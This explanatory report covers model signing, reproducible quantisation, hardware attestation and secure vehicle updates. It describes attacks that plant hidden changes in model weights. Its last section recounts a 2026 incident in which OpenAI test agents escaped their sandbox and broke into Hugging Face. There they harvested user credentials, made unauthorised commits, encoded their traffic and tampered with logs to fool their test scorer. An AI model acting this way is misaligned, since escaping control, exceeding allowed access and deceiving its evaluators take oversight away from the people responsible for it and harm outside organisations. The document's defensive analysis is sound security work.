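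The paper puts the saving for a 100 GB model at "minutes to seconds" but reports no measured times. The saving is possible in principle, since the connection it describes could move 100 GB to the GPU in about three seconds. The paper's CPU estimates are inconsistent, because it allows several minutes to hash 100 GB but 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or about a minute or less per 100 GB. The example code hashes the file and then has PyTorch read it from disk again, which leaves an interval between hashing and loading much like the one the design is meant to remove. Sentry is therefore better evidence that checking on a GPU is fast, although only for small models.

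### Origin is not safety

The main objection to model signing is that it proves where a model came from, not whether it is safe. A "Signed" badge could do harm if users mistake it for a safety rating.

Advocates accept this limit but say signing makes tampering traceable. If a model misbehaves, investigators can compare the running files with the signed manifest to see whether anyone changed them after release. If nobody did, the fault lies with the publisher, or with the settings and software around the model. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further, saying that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model. That holds only for users who verify the signature, and Kliukovkin's findings suggest that many servers don't check it.

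The advocates also reply that people can attach attestations to a signed model. An operator could refuse any model without a signed safety-test result, and could add its own rules, such as a ban on pickle files. This would address safety more directly, though the result would be only as reliable as the test.

OMS did not fully support this in 2025, and Maruseac and colleagues listed extra fields for such information as a future feature. Keeping attestations in separate files was also a problem, because a test report saved in the model's folder after signing would count as an added file and make verification fail. In December 2025 a developer, ralphbean (2025), proposed that the program skip attestation files by default, so they could accumulate over a model's life without invalidating the original signature. Each attestation would then need its own signature, since the model's signature would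 no longer cover it.

### Stolen keys and revocation

A thief who copies a publisher's private key can sign any model in the publisher's name, and `model-signing` will accept the signature. The program supports keeping the key in a hardware device that signs on request, which reduces this risk. Modelstamp can protect its records with a secret that signer and verifier share, and in Dhekne's tests it accepted a forgery by someone who held that secret. OMS instead lets verifiers check signatures with a public key, which can't be used to make them.

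Sigstore's short-lived certificates make theft much less useful, because a thief cannot sign with an expired certificate. An attacker who takes over the publisher's login, or the automated process that signs releases, can still obtain a new certificate. The forged signature will appear in the public log. Sigstore advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they did not make, and was developing a tool to do this. The log does not block the forgery, so users may load the model before the publisher notices.

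Once a publisher discovers that its signing key has been stolen, it has to get every verifier to stop trusting that key. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends withdrawing trust from a signer who has made false claims but doesn't set out a procedure for revoking a key. NVIDIA's instructions to customers don't include a step for checking whether its certificate is still valid. Saving a copy of the certificate protects a company against a break-in at NGC, but the company could keep accepting files signed with a stolen key unless it also follows NVIDIA's security notices.

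If a user removes a stolen bare key from the list of accepted signers, every model the publisher signed with it will fail verification, including legitimate ones, until the publisher signs them again. With Sigstore, the log records when each signature was made, so a verifier could reject only those made after the break-in. An operator that pinned a model's digest before the theft can safely keep running that model in the meantime, because a forged package will have a different digest even if its signature is valid.

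## Quantised copies that cannot be matched to the signed weights

A developer's signature covers the files that the developer released, but many people run a quantised copy that somebody else made from them. Going from 16 bits per weight to four cuts a model with eight billion weights from 16 GB to about 4 GB plus some overhead. Third parties make many of these copies, including six of the seven used in the study *PRISM* (2026); the seventh came from the model's developer. Some developers convert their own models. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, describes an automated process that converts, tests and publishes the company's Granite models.

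The developer's signature doesn't cover a third party's quantised copy, because the copy has a different digest. The third party's own signature would show only who made the copy. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai reported to what extent an outsider can match popular copies to their sources.

### Repeating the conversion

Independent re-derivation means repeating the conversion from the same inputs and comparing the result's digest with the published copy's. If they match, the copy is faithful to its source, and the checker does not have to trust whoever made it. Software developers call this approach reproducible builds. Liu and Tsai cite the Linux distribution Debian, whose tests can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in one release with identical bytes.

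To repeat a conversion, the checker needs to know how the converter stored the weights. The GGUF formats that most people use divide the weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight becomes a small whole number, or code, that the software later multiplies by the scale. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.21, −0.48 and 0.70 become the codes 2, −5 and 7, which the software reads back as 0.2, −0.5 and 0.7.

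The conversion program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest total error. Many people who convert models also supply a calibration file, called an importance matrix or imatrix, so that the program can favour the most important weights when it chooses a scale. They make this file by running the model on sample text and recording which weights matter most.

### What publishers disclose

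Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They read only the header of one file from each repository and searched the model cards, which are the descriptions that publishers write for users.

None of the 198 repositories recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion program). Only 19 model cards gave the release of llama.cpp, the program that most converters use. The source weights and any calibration file were available for 148 repositories. This count is lenient because it includes weights found in the repository of the copy's named base model, which may be an earlier model than the one the publisher converted. The count falls to 111 if the publisher must supply the full-precision file alongside the copy.

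The result was zero partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. A checker can still try to reproduce a file by guessing the environment, and accept the copy if the digests match. This worked for at least three of the 198.

### Reproducing eight files

Liu and Tsai tested how much the missing information matters on four repositories of Qwen models published by bartowski, who had supplied the full-precision source, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release for each model. They tried to reproduce one 4-bit and one 8-bit file from each repository. With only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files.

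They then supplied the precision of each tensor and a compiler setting that affects rounding, both of which the cards had left out. The label "Q4_K_M" stands for a standard mix of precisions, but the publisher had stored some tensors in the newer Qwen models more precisely than that. With both details, 7 of the 8 files matched exactly on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and 5 matched on arm64, the type in recent Macs.

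The file that failed on both processor types came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. None of six different builds reproduced more than 170 of its 339 tensors. The two further failures on arm64 were harmless. In each, the mismatch was in a single tensor with blocks of zeros, which the two processor types store as different bytes with the same numerical value.

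All four repositories belong to one publisher who discloses more than most, so the trial doesn't show how many of the other files an outsider could reproduce. The trial does extend beyond Qwen to the same publisher's 4-bit copy of an IBM Granite model, which matched in 263 of 363 tensors from the model card alone, and in all 363 once Liu and Tsai supplied the precision of each tensor.

Converters usually turn the developer's signed weights into a full-precision GGUF file first, and then quantise that file. Liu and Tsai repeated the first step for one model and got a file identical to the published one.

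They could not recreate a calibration file. Starting from the same model and sample text, they got slightly different values for all 186 entries, typically by about 0.005%. *Reproducible floating-point results* explains that computers round after each addition, so a long sum can depend on the order of its terms. The differences were small, but quantising with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A checker therefore needs the converter's own calibration file.

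These comparisons cover only the weights, because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path on the converter's computer into the metadata. A copy could match in every tensor and still contain a poisoned chat template or a hidden program like those in Mir2k's files.

### How a compiler setting changes the weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. To calculate a × b + c, a program can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can use a fused instruction that rounds only once, at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60:

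```
Two roundings:  1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, rounded to 5.61;  5.61 − 5.60   = 0.01
One rounding:   1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, kept in full;     5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088
```

Real computers keep far more digits, so the difference is tiny. But if two candidate scales for a block are almost equally good, that difference can change which one the program chooses, and a new scale can change the codes in that block.

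Liu and Tsai converted one Qwen model on an arm64 machine and an x86 machine with the same llama.cpp release. Each machine produced identical bytes when they repeated a conversion, but the two machines' outputs differed in three of the four formats tested. Only the compiler on the arm64 machine had used fused instructions. After Liu and Tsai turned fusing off with the setting `-ffp-contract=off`, all four formats matched. The developer of the packaging tool ggufpacker had already reported the cause and the remedy.

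The same setting has caused trouble in other software. *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"*, from the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, traces unexpected differences in a program's output to Apple's compiler, which began fusing by default in version 14. The fix was again to turn fusing off.

Software projects can often make builds reproducible by removing details such as timestamps, but that doesn't work here because the differences are in the weights. Turning off fusing had little effect on model quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this test. Liu and Tsai measured it for only one model of 1.5 billion parameters, on one collection of text. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not yet include the change that turns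 off fusing.

### Why an approximate match is weaker

If the build environment is unknown, a checker could accept a copy that is close enough to the rebuilt one. The two default builds differed in 0.22% of the weights, and half of those weights differed by less than 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a 4-bit code by one step usually changes a weight by about 20 times that much. A checker can therefore count the large differences and reject a copy that has too many.

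The limit has to be loose enough to accept honest copies from any likely environment. In Liu and Tsai's tests, a limit that accepted all the honest copies would have let an attacker make about two million one-step changes to the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

A careful attacker needs to change far fewer weights. Liu and Tsai changed only the weights that represent one word, and kept each change too small for the test to count. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistical tests they tried detected the changes. The attack worked on two of three prompts. Exact re-derivation would have exposed the changes.

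A checker could save work by rebuilding only a random sample of blocks and requiring those to match exactly. If one block in 1,000 is altered, each check has a 99.9% chance of missing the alteration. The chance that *k* checks all miss is about 0.999 to the power *k*, which falls to 5% when

*k* ≈ 1,000 × ln(20) ≈ 3,000.

So about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detection, however large the model is. Rarer tampering takes many more checks to detect. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks, and if an attacker alters 100 of them, a 95% chance of detection takes about 810,000 checks. In the "hot" example, 3,000 checks would almost certainly have missed the change. The checker also has to download the entire source file, about 14 GB for a model of this size, to confirm its signed digest. At that point, rebuilding the whole copy makes more sense.

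### What a conversion record must contain

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a record of the conversion. Their trial suggests that it has to include:

- the digest of the exact full-precision file that went into the conversion
- the precision of every tensor, in addition to the label of the standard mix
- the digest of the calibration file, which the converter must also publish
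- the llama.cpp release, the compiler settings and the processor type
- the tokenizer, chat template and other descriptive data

Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. Users could then look up a copy without rebuilding it. ggufpacker already publishes such results for the copies it packages.

None of the signing and provenance standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires all of this information. An OMS signature, for instance, covers a calibration file if the publisher includes one, but doesn't show that the converter used it. One draft standard records a digest of the conversion program. Someone who already has the program can check it against the digest, but no one else can use the digest to build an equivalent.

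Tan and colleagues want developers to sign more claims about training, including the data and code versions, software libraries, random seeds and processor type. They suggest storing some of these only as hashes. A checker could use a hash to confirm a guess, but would need the actual values to repeat the training run.

### Letting secure hardware vouch for the process

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) notes that rebuilding takes about as much computing power as the original run. That is manageable for a quantised copy, but few outsiders could repeat the training of a large model, even if they had the data. Some processors can instead run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and sign a report of what ran there.

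*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training, fine-tuning and quantising language models. The processor first records a digest of the software in the protected area. That software computes digests of the source weights, tokenizer and settings, carries out the conversion, and computes a digest of the result. The hardware signs all these digests together with evidence that the GPU was running in its own protected mode. Anyone can check the signature without seeing the model or repeating the work.

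Quantising an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 813 seconds with these measurements and 774 seconds without them. Both runs used the protected mode, so the difference excludes any time that mode adds. The test used a GPU-based quantisation method, and Liu and Tsai think exact rebuilding may be impossible for methods of this kind.

Training data are harder to cover, because they may not fit in protected memory and the program reads them from disk in random order. PAL\*M uses a method like Sentry's lattice hashing, but it assigns a number to each training record and multiplies instead of adding. This added 24 minutes to a 401-minute training run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

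*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines the two approaches. Fine-tuning runs at full speed on ordinary hardware while the system records cryptographic commitments to the intermediate results. Secure hardware later recomputes parts of the work and compares them with the commitments.

A hardware report is only useful to someone who knows what digest the protected software should have. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system for attesting ordinary software builds in which the protected software is itself reproducible. Anyone can rebuild that software once to learn the expected digest, then use the digest to check every report. Hardware attestation therefore still depends on a rebuild, but only of one standard program rather than every model.

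The report may also miss an attack that happens while the program is running. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, note that existing systems record the software's starting state, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in a machine learning library could replace the weights after the system has measured them. Their remedy, EVOLVE, checks the running program's writes to memory, except those to temporary local variables, and records any that break the rules. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a simple neural network. They did not measure the slowdown for a large language model.

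Checkers who rely on attestation must also trust the hardware. PAL\*M's guarantees exclude physical attacks on the machine, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone could extract the secret behind the signed reports of one generation of AMD server processors. Rebuilding a copy avoids this dependence, so Liu and Tsai would use attestation only where rebuilding is impossible.

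### Faithful copies of harmful inputs

Both methods can show that a conversion followed its stated steps, but not that the inputs were safe. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights whose harmful behaviour appears only after conversion to GGUF. Someone who converted these weights honestly would produce the harmful copy, and anyone who repeated the conversion honestly would get a matching one.

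A converter could also choose a calibration file that makes the copy worse in a particular way. The conversion record would identify the file, and anyone who rebuilt the copy with it would get the same digest. To find the harm, someone would have to examine the calibration data or test the quantised copy, since tests of the original weights might not reveal it.

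## Old but validly signed updates: over-the-air updates to vehicles

A signature remains valid after the publisher replaces the file it covers, so an attacker can do harm using only genuine but outdated files. This is a serious risk for vehicles, because many cars use machine learning models to recognise lanes, signs and pedestrians. The manufacturer can replace these models with over-the-air updates, which the car receives through its own internet connection. The car has to check for itself whether an update is current, even though it may have been offline for weeks.

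### Attacks that use genuine files

Suppose that release 7 of a car's perception model sometimes misses cyclists at dusk, and release 8 corrects this. The manufacturer signed both releases.

In a rollback attack, the attacker sends the signed files of release 7 to a car that already runs release 8, and the fault returns. In a freeze attack, the car still runs release 7, and the attacker keeps answering its requests with the old signed files so that the car never detects release 8.

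A mix-and-match attack combines files from different releases. For example, if release 8 numbers its object types differently from release 7, a release 7 planning model paired with a release 8 perception model might treat a pedestrian as a road sign, even though both models are genuine.

The Update Framework's *Security* lists all three among the known attacks on update systems. The attacker doesn't need a signing key, only a way to answer the car's requests, such as control of a download server or the network between the server and the car.

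### How The Update Framework works

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for update systems. Its developers began work in 2009, building on research that found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. An OMS signature covers one model package. TUF adds signed statements about which files are current, and these expire unless the publisher renews them.

The Update Framework (TUF) divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and signed file. Its specification advises publishers to keep all keys offline except the timestamp key, though some publishers also automate the snapshot role.

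| Role | What its signed file contains |
|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs |
| Targets | The digest and size of every update file |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file |
| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the current snapshot file |

There can be several targets files because the targets role can let others, such as a parts supplier, sign for their own software. Every signed file has a version number and an expiry date. To look for an update, a device goes through these steps:

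1. It starts from a root file that the manufacturer installed and looks for newer ones. It accepts each new root file only if enough keys from the old file and enough keys from the new one have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date. If the version number has not changed, there is nothing new and the device stops.
3. It downloads the snapshot file and compares it with the digest in the timestamp file. It also checks that no targets file has disappeared or gone back to a lower version number.
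4. It downloads the targets file and checks that it is the version the snapshot file lists.
5. It downloads the update and checks its size and digest against the targets file.

The device also checks signatures and expiry dates at steps 3 and 4. If any check fails, it discards the new file and keeps what it has.

A role's threshold is the number of signatures it needs. The deployment guide for Uptane, an adaptation of TUF for vehicles, suggests five of eight keys for the root role and three of four for the targets role. A thief who copies only one of these keys can't sign anything that devices will accept.

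### An attempted rollback

Suppose the car is running release 8 and has stored timestamp version 120, snapshot version 40 and targets version 12. The attacker saved a complete set of signed files when release 7 was current: timestamp version 95, snapshot version 31, targets version 9 and the model.

The attacker sends timestamp 95, which has a valid signature. The car compares 95 with the stored 120, rejects the file and reports a possible rollback attack, so it never downloads the old model.

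The attacker could instead wait until the manufacturer publishes timestamp 121, snapshot 41 and targets 13, then pass on some of these genuine files and replace the rest with old ones.

| Genuine new files | Old file | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp 121 | Snapshot 31 | Its digest differs from the one in the timestamp file |
| Timestamp 121, snapshot 41 | Targets 9 | The snapshot file lists version 13 |
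| Timestamp 121, snapshot 41, targets 13 | Release 7 model | Its digest differs from the one in the targets file |

The version comparison works only if the car keeps a record of the versions it has received. A car that left the factory with release 7 and has never been online has no later version number stored, so it can't rule out release 7. The software must also perform the checks correctly. Cybersecurity Help, a site that lists software flaws, describes a Go implementation of TUF that checked for rollback incorrectly in every role except root, so an attacker could force devices to install older software.

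In a freeze attack, the attacker sends the car the same files it already has, so checking version numbers doesn't stop it. The expiry date limits how long the attack can go undetected. If the timestamp file expires after a day, the car can tell within a day that something is wrong, although it still can't get the update.

Checking whether files have expired requires a reliable clock, since an attacker who can set the car's clock back can make expired files look current. The Uptane guide advises against using satellite navigation signals for the time because attackers can easily fake them.

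### What each stolen key allows

In 2008 an attacker broke into a signing system at Red Hat, a Linux company, and signed several malicious versions of a widely used program. Red Hat had no secure way to make its users' machines stop trusting the signing key. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues cite this case in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). They describe what an attacker with each role's keys could do to a device that uses TUF, assuming the attacker has enough keys to meet the role's threshold and can answer the device's requests.

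| Stolen keys | Install malicious software? | Freeze the device? | Mix files from different releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another role's file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until another role's file expires | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
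| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who has only the targets keys cannot use them, because the device accepts a targets file only if the snapshot file lists it, and a snapshot file only if the timestamp file lists it. But a publisher who automates both the timestamp and snapshot roles may keep both keys on one server. An attacker who breaks into that server gets both keys, and the offline targets keys are the only protection left against malicious software.

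Someone who steals the timestamp key can also sign a file with a very high version number, which makes the device reject every later genuine file as too old. To recover, the publisher replaces the key through the root role. The device then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files and accepts the publisher's normal numbering again.

### What Uptane adds for vehicles

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which run the brakes, cameras and other parts. The right combination of software differs from car to car, so the manufacturer has to select it on request. This requires keeping signing keys on a connected server. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that earlier systems could either customise updates in this way or limit the damage from a break-in, but not both.

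Uptane avoids the choice by using two repositories, each with all four TUF roles. In the Image repository, staff use offline keys to sign a list of all available images, which are files of code or data for a control unit. In the Director repository, an automated process selects the images for each car and signs the selection with online keys. A unit that performs full verification installs an image only if both repositories describe it identically.

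The Uptane standard also recommends a release counter for each image. Suppose an attacker takes over the Director and instructs the car to go back from release 8 to release 7. The Image repository lists release 7 with counter 7, which is lower than the car's current 8, so the car rejects the update. If the attacker changes the counter to 9 in the Director's list, the car still rejects the update because the two repositories' counters don't match. A manufacturer that doesn't use release counters doesn't get this protection.

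Some control units are too slow or have too little memory for all these checks, so Uptane allows them partial verification.

| | Full verification | Partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| Where Uptane allows it | Any unit; compulsory for the main unit that downloads updates | Only units that receive updates from the main unit |
| What the unit checks | The signed files of both repositories, and whether they agree | The Director's targets file |
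| If an attacker has the Director's targets key | The unit still rejects images that the Image repository does not list | The attacker can install malicious software by also sending traffic on the car's internal network |
| Replacing a stolen key | Possible over the air | No fully secure way over the air |

A unit that runs a perception model needs a fast processor, so it can probably perform full verification. Even with full verification, an attacker who controls the Director can select genuine software images that do not work together. The deployment guide recommends that after such a break-in the manufacturer inspect and update the cars by hand, for example at dealerships. This would be slow and expensive for a large fleet.

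Uptane also produces a record of what each car runs. Every control unit signs a report listing the name, size and digests of its installed image and any attack it detected. The main unit combines these reports into a vehicle version manifest and sends it to the Director. The guide advises manufacturers to keep the manifests and the Director's selections in a database where the automated process can add entries but not change or delete them. An attacker who has a unit's key can still send false reports.

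### Returning to an earlier model on purpose

The counters that prevent an attacker from installing an old model also prevent the manufacturer from doing so. Suppose release 9 of the perception model makes cars brake for shadows, and the manufacturer wants them to run release 8 again. A chatbot operator can switch its own servers back, but each car has to accept the old model as an update, and the counter blocks it because 8 is lower than 9.

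The manufacturer could give every release the same counter, since Uptane accepts an equal number. The deployment guide advises against this because an attacker who took over the Director could then install any old release too. It recommends signing a new targets file in the Image repository that lists the old model with a higher counter:

```
                     model        digest      release counter
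Original release     release 8    unchanged   8
Faulty release       release 9    new         9
Controlled return    release 8    unchanged   10
```

The car receives the same model file as before, with a new signed statement that this file is now current. Counter 9 would be enough for the car to accept it, but counter 10 also prevents an attacker who controls the Director from sending the car back to the faulty release. The attacker can't use the manufacturer's method either, because it requires the Image repository's offline keys.

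Restoring the old release this way is slow. If the targets role needs three of four keys, the manufacturer has to bring three offline keys into use while cars running the faulty release are still braking for shadows. The old release may also lack a security fix that the faulty one included. Uptane lets an image update only code or only data, so a manufacturer that keeps the two separate could restore the old weights and keep the newer code.

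An interrupted installation is simpler to handle because the unit needs only a working copy of its previous software. If a unit has no room to store the new image separately, Uptane recommends backing up the old one elsewhere before overwriting it. According to the testing company UL, the UN's rules on vehicle software require restoring the previous state after a failed or interrupted update.

### What UN Regulation No. 156 requires

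UN Regulation No. 156, which entered into force on 22 January 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its software update management system, the processes by which it prepares and delivers updates. The manufacturer must also document how it secures the update process and protects the software identification numbers in the car from unauthorised changes. The approval form does not prescribe a method such as Uptane.

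A software identification number, or RXSWIN, links software to the regulation under which authorities approved it. In UL's example, the number for steering software would begin with "RX79" because UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering. The manufacturer assigns the rest of the number. Unlike a digest, an RXSWIN cannot be computed from the files, so it identifies the right software only if the manufacturer's records are correct.

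The text in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to document for every update:

- its purpose
- which systems or functions it may affect, and which of these have type approval (official permission for a vehicle design)
- whether it affects compliance with those approvals or any approved setting
- whether the manufacturer asked an approval body to approve it
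- how and under what conditions the car can install it
- confirmation that installation will be safe and secure
- confirmation that the update passed verification and validation

The manufacturer must also record the configuration of the relevant approved systems before and after the update, including hardware and software versions. For each RXSWIN, it keeps a register of the software before and after the change, with data such as hash values for checking integrity. It must list the target vehicles and confirm that the update is compatible with their last known configuration.

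If an update to a perception model caused accidents, these records would help investigators identify which vehicles were due to receive it and what it replaced. They could then use Uptane's manifests to see which cars had installed it. The list for each update does not require the manufacturer to identify who inside the company approved the update, or to include test results when confirming that a model passed its tests.

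If the car does not store its RXSWINs, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the approval authority and update the declaration whenever the versions change. Anyone with suitable equipment must be able to read the versions through the car's standard diagnostic port. The approval documents must remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes a proposal that certificates state which version of the regulation they cover, because a new series of amendments may require manufacturers to change their management systems. In 2026, a UN working group discussed which other regulations should use RXSWINs and reviewed the software requirements in draft global rules for automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

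### How far vehicles use these protections

*Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*, a 2019 survey, cited two studies that found Uptane vulnerable to rollback because the car did not check versions properly during installation. Under the current standard, each unit should compare release counters before it installs an image, which fixes this weakness where manufacturers use the counters.

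*Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) found that many approaches to over-the-air updates still lacked rollback protection, although adoption of Uptane had grown since 2016. The paper reviewed published research, so its finding does not show how many cars on the road are vulnerable. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) still listed rollback among the risks and recommended secure version management with cryptographically protected update logs.

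There is little public documentation of how individual carmakers deliver driving and perception models. Uptane's guide names two companies that sell compatible products, HERE Technologies and Airbiquity, but this doesn't show which cars use those products or for what. Its examples of data in an image include engine settings and maps, but not neural networks. The design allows a carmaker to send a perception model through Uptane, but the guide doesn't document a case of this. The standard also lists medical devices and autonomous aircraft as possible uses, but reports no results from either.

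To tell whether a particular car would reject release 7, an outsider would need to know whether its manufacturer uses release counters and whether the unit running the model does full or partial verification.

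## Proving after a break-in that no model was changed: Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face and gained permission to change some of its source code. The company then had to find out whether the agents had altered anything its users download. It had to check files it had already published, on systems the agents had partly controlled, whereas a car can reject a bad update before installing it.

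The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, both with reduced safeguards, and concluded that they were looking for the solutions to the test. The agents escaped the test environment and were active inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, obtaining administrator access to some groups of servers.

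### What Hugging Face found

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It described the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean". Hugging Face released a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

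*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the longer account, reports that Hugging Face confirmed the agents had write access to source code. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated workflows. The published images and packages matched the expected digests.

In August OpenAI published its own technical report, which is somewhat at odds with part of this account. The agents had modified a private source repository at Hugging Face and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add their change to the main code. The pull request started an automated workflow that ran the agents' code and contacted an outside address. The proposed change was not merged, released or deployed.

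A pull request needs a branch with at least one commit, so the agents must have made a commit that nobody at Hugging Face had authorised. Dubach states the finding more narrowly in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writing that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that shipped in its software. Both companies' accounts are consistent with that version.

Workflows like this often have the credentials for publishing software, so code that is never merged into the main version can still reach users if the workflow runs it and publishes the result. Reviewing the main code would not reveal this, but comparing the published packages with known digests would reveal any that had been replaced.

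Hugging Face's three findings rest on different evidence:

| What users rely on | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Container images and packages | They match the expected digests | A comparison of bytes |
| Source code | No unauthorised change shipped | A review of the code's history |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | A search that found no traces |

The digest comparison covered the company's own software, but neither the disclosure nor noze's summary describes a similar comparison for the models. The finding that no model was changed may well be right, since the agents were looking for test solutions and had no evident reason to alter models. But a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a matching digest, because it depends on how complete the records were.

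The agents also had a way to change models without breaking into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. Anyone with such a credential can upload files in the owner's name. To rule out altered models, Hugging Face therefore had to check those accounts' activity as well as its own systems.

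### Who held the expected digests

A match proves little if the intruder could also have changed the expected digest. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary states where Hugging Face kept its expected digests or whether the agents could have reached them. Some possible locations would protect the digests much better than others.

| Where the reference digest is | What an intruder must also alter |
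|---|---|
| On the same server as the file | One more file on that server |
| In the company's separate release records | A second internal system |
| In another organisation's public records | That organisation's systems |
| With users who saved it before the break-in | Every saved copy |

Investigators can check some of Hugging Face's software against copies held outside the company. Hugging Face publishes Python libraries through the Python Package Index, which another organisation runs and which does not let a publisher replace a released file under the same name. An intruder with the right credentials could still publish a new version there, so investigators also have to look for unplanned releases.

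Hugging Face signs the container images it supplies to Dell's customers and publishes their digests. Its *Supply chain security* gives customers a command for checking the signature. The command accepts a signature from any automated workflow in any of the company's GitHub repositories, so an intruder who could change what one of those workflows builds might obtain a valid signature for an altered image. A customer who had saved the image's digest before July would still notice the difference.

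A saved version name gives much less protection than a saved digest, because an attacker may be able to attach the name to different files. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* describes an attack on the security scanner Trivy in which the attacker could replace 76 of the 77 version tags. The project had locked the remaining release against changes. OpenAI's agents did something similar within OpenAI's own network, where they got a software cache to store their image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other system had run it. A system that requested the trusted image by digest would have rejected the substitute.

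Users may hold the best references for checking the public models. Each model on Hugging Face is a repository in Git, a program that keeps each saved version of a set of files as a commit. Git computes a commit's identifier from the files and the previous commit's identifier, so changing an old commit also changes the identifiers of all later commits. For a large weight file, the commit contains the file's SHA-256 digest. Someone who pinned a commit before 11 July could download the model again, recompute the digests and compare them with those in the pinned commit.

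Thousands of people have copies of the most popular models, so if an intruder changed one of those on the hub, somebody could almost certainly prove it. Many other models may have no copy outside the hub.

### What outsiders confirmed

Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists in July, but noze noted after the second account that independent confirmation was still missing. The most useful outside support came from OpenAI, which had its own records of what its agents did and hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate the findings. OpenAI and Hugging Face both reported that the agents' change to the source code never reached a release. But OpenAI caused the incident and has an interest in how serious it appears.

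METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a 91-page analysis in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and they focused on how the agents worked together. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* examined more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories.

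These reviews help to establish how the attack unfolded, but METR, Redwood Research and HiddenLayer did not set out to check the hub's models against trusted digests. The public evidence that no model changed therefore comes mainly from Hugging Face itself.

The company has corrected other parts of its account. Dubach lists changes to the stated length of the intrusion and to the description of the datasets the agents accessed. He considers such corrections a sign of good reporting if they are dated, because readers can then see what the company knew at each point.

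### Why a victim's own logs are weak evidence

An ordinary log is a file or database to which programs add a line for each event. Administrators can usually edit or delete those lines, and so can an intruder with administrator access. If an intruder replaces a model and then deletes the line that recorded it, the log will look the same to an investigator as if the model had never been replaced.

Noze's summary lists "cleanup" among the agents' activities on the last day at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored their test.

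Hugging Face did have records from outside its own systems. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a separate code sandbox, according to the passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents needed these logs for their own work, so they had little reason to falsify them. But the company counted only the actions it could recover, so it cannot use the logs to prove that there were no others.

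Investigators can also misread a complete log. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out the encoding.

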